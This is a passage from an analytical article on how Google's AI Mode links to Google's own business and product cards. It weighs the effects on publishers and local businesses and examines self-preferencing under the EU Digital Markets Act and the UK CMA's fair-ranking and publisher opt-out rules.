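Website statistics can therefore make the cards look worse for local businesses than they are, but they can also hide a real loss. AI Mode often shows several cards together, so someone who might have booked on one restaurant's website can easily compare it with its competitors and choose another. To tell these cases apart, a study would have to count the calls, bookings and requests for directions that come from cards in AI Mode, which neither experiment reported.

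Business cards may take the most visits from sites that help people choose between businesses, such as newspapers, directories and review sites. Someone who might have picked an Italian restaurant from a newspaper's list of the best ones can use the cards to choose from Google's photos and reviews instead. The restaurant still gets the booking, but the newspaper doesn't get the visit.

Most of publishers' losses so far must have other causes. Business Insider's visits from unpaid search had already fallen by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, before AI Mode's US launch, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The article also cites the marketing agency Seer Interactive's finding that unpaid click-through rates fell by 41% in a year even for searches without an AI Overview, for reasons that are still unclear. Business cards are especially unlikely to be a major cause for news sites, since few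 questions about the news involve finding a local business.

Almost all the evidence from the new reports about local businesses comes from a marketing agency's own clients. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that on most of these clients' sites, the click-through rate was higher from AI features than from regular search. Perhaps people who click through to a plumber's website from an AI answer have already decided that they need a plumber. The figures count only clicks to the businesses' websites, so they leave out anyone who opened a business's card and phoned.

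## Whether Google is unfairly favouring itself

Critics accuse Google of using AI Mode to keep people on its own pages. Much of the criticism followed SE Ranking's February 2026 study, in which most google.com citations opened more search results. Profound's report, published about four months later, covered business and product cards. The kind of link matters because the question under competition law is whether Google treats one of its services better than a rival's, and the answer may differ between a restaurant's card and a page of search results.

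### What the critics object to

WIRED's March 2026 report *Google's AI Search Results Love to Refer You Back to Google* quotes Mordy Oberstein, SE Ranking's head of brand, who argued that it hardly matters how often people click on AI Mode's citations if the link "just takes you to another Google result". Rand Fishkin, a co-founder of SparkToro, told WIRED that the biggest beneficiary of Google's traffic is now Google. Fishkin sees this as part of a wider change in which search engines and social networks keep the visitors they used to send elsewhere.

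Critics usually attribute Google's self-citation to advertising. SE Ranking argues that people who stay on Google use more of its other services and see more sponsored content, and WIRED points out that more searches bring in more ad revenue. This is plausible for links that open a results page, since Google sells ads there. It's less obvious for a business card, because someone who finds a restaurant's phone number and calls has no reason to search again. Neither WIRED nor SE Ranking gives figures for the ad revenue from these links.

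Another objection comes from Azeem Ahmad, strategy director at Reflect Digital, who told SE Ranking that a platform controlling both the distribution and the sourcing of information risks narrowing the range of voices and expertise people come across. SE Ranking's data don't really show this. A results page lists many websites, a business card contains customers' reviews, and SE Ranking collected more outside links per keyword in February 2026 than in June 2025. But Ahmad has a point about what people notice. A reader who sees a newspaper's name beside a sentence learns that the newspaper covered the subject, even without clicking, while a link to another search doesn't give them that information.

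Alex Wright, a managing SEO partner at the advertising group dentsu, told SE Ranking that the numbers weren't surprising after years of Google trying to keep users in its "ecosystem". Wright is more worried about patents that describe how Google could generate whole pages for online shops within its results. Google may not build what they describe, though the checkout in AI Mode is a step in that direction.

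These critics know the subject well but aren't neutral. SE Ranking used the study to promote its AI Mode tracker, and marketers have clients who depend on traffic from Google.

### Google's reply and the case for the cards

A Google spokesperson told WIRED that some of the links "are more like shortcuts" to likely follow-up questions and help people find more web links. The spokesperson said these shortcuts "aren't intended to replace links to the web" and compared them to the "People also ask" questions in ordinary search.

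Google said this only about "some of the links" and didn't explain what the others are for. Google also described what it intends, which isn't evidence of what happens.

The statement came before Profound's report and doesn't address the cards. The best argument for the cards is that they often serve the user better than a homepage would. Someone who wants dinner tonight needs to know whether a restaurant is open, where it is and what other customers thought. A card puts all of this in one place, while the restaurant's homepage might open with a large photo and an outdated menu. Much of the information on the card also comes from the owner.

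This is a good answer to a restaurant owner who complains about lost visits, but a weaker one to Yelp or Tripadvisor, which also have pages with a restaurant's hours, photos and reviews. If people are better off with a page like that, Yelp can reasonably ask why AI Mode links the restaurant's name to Google's version.

### How the law defines self-preferencing

*Self-preferencing* means a platform treats its own services better than rivals' comparable services. The main precedent in EU competition law is Google Shopping, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently while its algorithms demoted rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024, but said that a dominant company doesn't break the law simply by favouring its own products. The conduct must also fall outside normal competition and be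 capable of harming competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets a stricter rule for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) applies that rule to Google Search. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains how the decision turns the rule into a three-part test.

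The Commission first asks whether Google is offering a service separate from its search engine. EU law describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box on the results page becomes a separate service if it does another job, such as letting people filter and compare offers before they buy. It can also be separate because of where its contents come from, such as a selected group of suppliers.

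The Commission then looks for other companies in Google's results that offer similar services. Google argued that a service is similar only if users would treat it as an alternative. The Commission disagreed and compared what the services do and how they work.

Finally, the Commission asks whether Google treats its own service better than rival services. It counts every kind of prominence as ranking, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. If Google gives rivals equal prominence only when they become its business partners, and has no good reason for that condition, the treatment isn't equal, because the rivals have become suppliers to Google's own service.

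Under the DMA, the Commission doesn't have to prove harm, so Yelp wouldn't need to show that it lost visits. The lack of data on visits from AI Mode would therefore be much less of an obstacle than in a case like Google Shopping.

Google mainly disputed that these boxes are separate services. It pointed out that the DMA's definition of search results includes information in any format, even direct answers. It also argued that search engines need data feeds and licensed data because crawling can miss information or find it too late. Google thought the Commission needed evidence that people use a box for a different purpose. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged each box by its functions, not by what users think they are doing.

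The decision concerns Google's ordinary results pages. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to AI Mode, but the outcome would depend on the type of link.

### Business cards

The Commission has found that Google offers a service for finding local places that is separate from its search engine. A card about one restaurant is less clearly part of such a service, because it doesn't compare anything. An answer with a card for each of eight restaurants is closer to the Commission's description, especially if the user can narrow the choice with a follow-up question.

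The argument that cards contain a business's own data may hurt Google. The Commission treated the hotel box, which combines crawled pages with licensed data, users' contributions and information from hotels, as a separate service. A card looks less like the product of a search across all websites when it depends more on what owners enter in their Business Profiles.

A self-preferencing case would compare Google's card with pages on Yelp and Tripadvisor, which also help people choose between local businesses. A restaurant's own website serves a different purpose, so Profound's warning that AI Mode no longer sends people to a company's homepage is mostly about the relationship between a business and its customers.

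Unequal treatment seems fairly likely, though the evidence is old. In SE Ranking's June 2025 data, most links in the text of AI Mode's answers opened Google's business cards. If restaurant names still open Google's cards while Yelp's page appears in a list at the side, Google has the more prominent position. The Commission objected to something similar in ordinary search, where buttons for directions and table reservations led to Google Maps, while competing services had no comparable link to their own maps.

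Google could argue that it chooses its own card because the business owner has checked the opening hours. That might justify some of these links, but Google would need to show that it also considers Yelp's information and applies the same standard to it.

### Product panels

Product panels fit the Commission's reasoning more closely, because they compare several sellers' prices and use data from shops' feeds. The Commission found that both free product listings and product ads in ordinary search form a separate service, similar to a price-comparison site.

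The rivals in this case are price-comparison sites such as Kelkoo. Sports Direct isn't one of them, because it sells the shoes and its offer can appear inside the panel. A panel could therefore send Sports Direct plenty of customers and still put Kelkoo at a disadvantage.

In Europe, comparison sites can supply offers to the product pages that open from Google's ordinary results, but only by sending their data through a Google system. The Commission said this kind of condition turns rivals into suppliers. If AI Mode's panels work the same way, a few Kelkoo offers inside them wouldn't amount to equal treatment, though Google might argue that they show comparison sites can take part.

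The EU decision covers Google's product ads, but the UK rule described below excludes paid results. DataForSEO described the shoe links in its example as ads, so UK law might treat those panels differently from free listings.

### Links to more search results

Critics complain most about these links, but the legal test fits them less well than any others. When AI Mode links a film's title to a Google search, it promotes Google's search engine. If AI Mode is part of that search engine, the link does not favour a separate service.

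It's also hard to name a comparable rival. The closest is another search engine, such as Bing, but few people who use AI Mode would expect its links to open a Bing search. A newspaper's review of *Sinners* might be far more useful than a results page, but a review and a search engine serve different purposes. The newspaper could fairly complain about losing a link and still not have a good self-preferencing case.

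The argument would be stronger if regulators decided that AI Mode was a separate service, because one Google service would then be promoting another. The existing EU decision may also apply to what people see after they click, if the results page contains Google's hotel or shopping boxes.

### Why counting citations isn't enough

Suppose AI Mode recommends eight restaurants, links each name to a Google card and lists one Yelp page at the side. Google.com then has eight of the nine citations, or 89%. The system might have compared Google's and Yelp's information on each restaurant and chosen Google's every time because it was more complete. Or Google might have programmed it to attach Google cards without checking Yelp. A tracker would record 89% in both cases, but only the second would clearly be unequal treatment.

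A low percentage can be just as misleading. If an answer has one Google card at the top, with photos and a booking button, and nine Yelp links in a list that few people open, google.com has 10% of the citations but by far the best position.

The share for google.com also combines links that raise different legal questions, because a product panel has several competitors and a Google help page has no real one. To investigate self-preferencing, a tracker would have to separate these links, compare Google's cards with rival pages that could have answered the same question, and record where each link appeared and what the user could do with it. Even then, only Google could show which criteria its system had applied.

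### What regulators have done so far

The main cases and rules concern either Google's treatment of rival services or its use of publishers' articles to write AI answers.

| Case or rule | Does it cover AI Mode? | Main subject | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Google Shopping case | No | Self-preferencing | Fine in 2017, upheld in 2024 |
| EU Digital Markets Act case on Google Search | Not in the decision, but talks continue | Self-preferencing | Decision on 23 July 2026 |
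| EU antitrust investigation into Google's AI features | Yes | Use of publishers' content | Opened on 9 December 2025 |
| European Publishers Council complaint to the Commission | Yes | Use of publishers' content | February 2026 |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Yes | Fair ranking, including self-preferencing | Google must comply by 17 December 2026 |
| UK publisher requirement | Yes | Use of publishers' content | Imposed on 3 June 2026, with nine months to implement |

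### The EU cases

In the DMA case, the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services, including shopping, local places, hotels and Google Maps. It fined Google €460 million, about 0.13% of its parent company's annual turnover, and gave it 60 days to comply. That period ended on 21 September 2026, counting from the date of the decision. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence or by removing the extra prominence from its own. It said in July that it was considering an appeal, but an appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

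The decision doesn't cover AI Mode, but the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The announcement gives no details, and PPC Land reports that the talks have no timetable. Equal treatment in AI Mode could mean that a restaurant's name opens a choice between Google, Yelp and Tripadvisor, or that it doesn't open a Google card.

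The legal status of AI answers is also unsettled. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court that heard a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product under Article 6(5). It acknowledged that it was still unclear whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

The EU's antitrust investigation does cover AI Mode, but it concerns a different problem. Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission is worried about Google using publishers' content in AI answers without appropriate compensation. Publishers also couldn't refuse without losing access to Google Search. The European Publishers Council's complaint is about the same issue. WIRED reported in March that Google has deals with some news publishers but doesn't appear to pay sites for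 appearing in AI Overviews or AI Mode. (WIRED's parent company, Condé Nast, has a partnership with OpenAI, one of Google's competitors.)

If the Commission rules against Google, newspapers might receive payment or gain more control over their articles. Google could still attach its own cards to the names of restaurants and products.

### The UK's fair ranking rule

The UK has gone further than the EU in applying a self-preferencing rule to AI Mode. In October 2025 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* names AI Mode and requires Google to apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own services and equivalent services from others. The rule takes effect on 17 December 2026.

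However, the rule leaves Google a lot of freedom over its cards. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* use Google's flights box as an example. Google may fill the box entirely with its own data, but it must use fair criteria to decide how high the box appears among other results. For restaurants, this suggests that Google can keep Yelp's reviews out of its cards, but can't put the cards above Yelp's pages just because the cards are its own.

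It's unclear how the rule applies when the card opens from a restaurant's name. Google could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the link is part of the card's design. Yelp could argue that it does because Google chose its own page over an equivalent one. The CMA's notes don't discuss this situation.

Yelp and Kelkoo, among the companies most affected, had wanted the rule to extend to paid results or to the design of particular search features, according to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA replied that it had seen no new evidence or arguments to justify a broader rule. It may still introduce separate measures for specialised search services, a category that could include both companies.

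Google also obtained an exemption that lets it depart from the equal-criteria requirement for up to six months after launching a new feature in the UK, if this is strictly necessary to find out how useful the feature is. The exemption doesn't automatically cover improvements to existing features, so Google would probably need the CMA's approval to use it when redesigning its current business cards.

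In its March response to the CMA's proposals, Google (2026) wrote that it doesn't give its own products special treatment and that the CMA's reviews had found "no direct evidence" that it does. A lack of direct evidence doesn't establish that Google treats everyone equally, and four months later the European Commission concluded that Google does favour its own products in ordinary search. Google and the Commission may disagree partly because they define *ranking* differently, since the Commission includes pictures, filters and other display features. Search Engine Journal reports that Google again called its ranking systems fair and transparent after the CMA imposed the rule.

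The rule's transparency requirements may help outsiders judge these claims. Google will have to explain how it ranks and presents results in AI Mode, and give at least 15 business days' notice of significant changes that it can explain. The notice period rises to 30 days if websites can act to limit the effect on their ranking. If a change in Google's ranking criteria or policies leads to a future increase in cards, the increase might therefore come with an official explanation, at least in the UK. Google doesn't have to reveal details that would help people manipulate its results.

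### The opt-out from AI answers

The UK's other requirement, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), lets publishers stop Google from using their content to write AI answers or train its models. Google also has to attribute publishers' content clearly and give them data on how people engage with it. It must not rank a site lower in ordinary search for opting out.

Google began testing a setting for this in Search Console on the day the CMA imposed the requirement, starting with some site owners in the UK. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says Google will extend it worldwide after testing. *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, a blog post by the marketing agency Herdl, says some site owners in the US could already see it.

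According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, the setting includes or excludes a whole property (Search Console's term for a registered site), and inclusion is the default. A newspaper can't use it to leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. Several publishers asked for separate controls, but the CMA wasn't convinced they were necessary. The CMA did require control over individual pages, which this setting doesn't provide. Google has until early March 2027 to implement all the changes.

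Search Engine Journal cites data from the tracking company NewzDash showing that Google sometimes places Top Stories, its carousel of news articles, inside AI Overviews in the US. A newspaper that opts out of AI answers might therefore lose its place in some of those carousels.

The opt-out doesn't limit Google's own cards, and it could raise google.com's share of citations. Suppose an answer has four Google cards and four outside links, two of them to the same newspaper. If the newspaper opts out and Google doesn't replace its links, google.com's share rises from 50% to 67% without Google adding anything. A restaurant that opted out would presumably keep its card, since the setting applies to websites and Google's description doesn't mention Business Profiles.

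The requirement also does not make Google pay for content. The CMA hopes that being able to leave will strengthen publishers' negotiating position. *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), published in January, set out the CMA's plan to wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers. By June, after Google announced further AI changes to Search, the CMA was prepared to bring that work forward if necessary.

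Before trying the opt-out, some publishers, including the *Daily Mail* and Trusted Reviews, wanted to know how many visits they would lose (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had to give UK publishers click data by 3 December. A month before the deadline, it still had nothing to announce (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). It released the data on 1 December.
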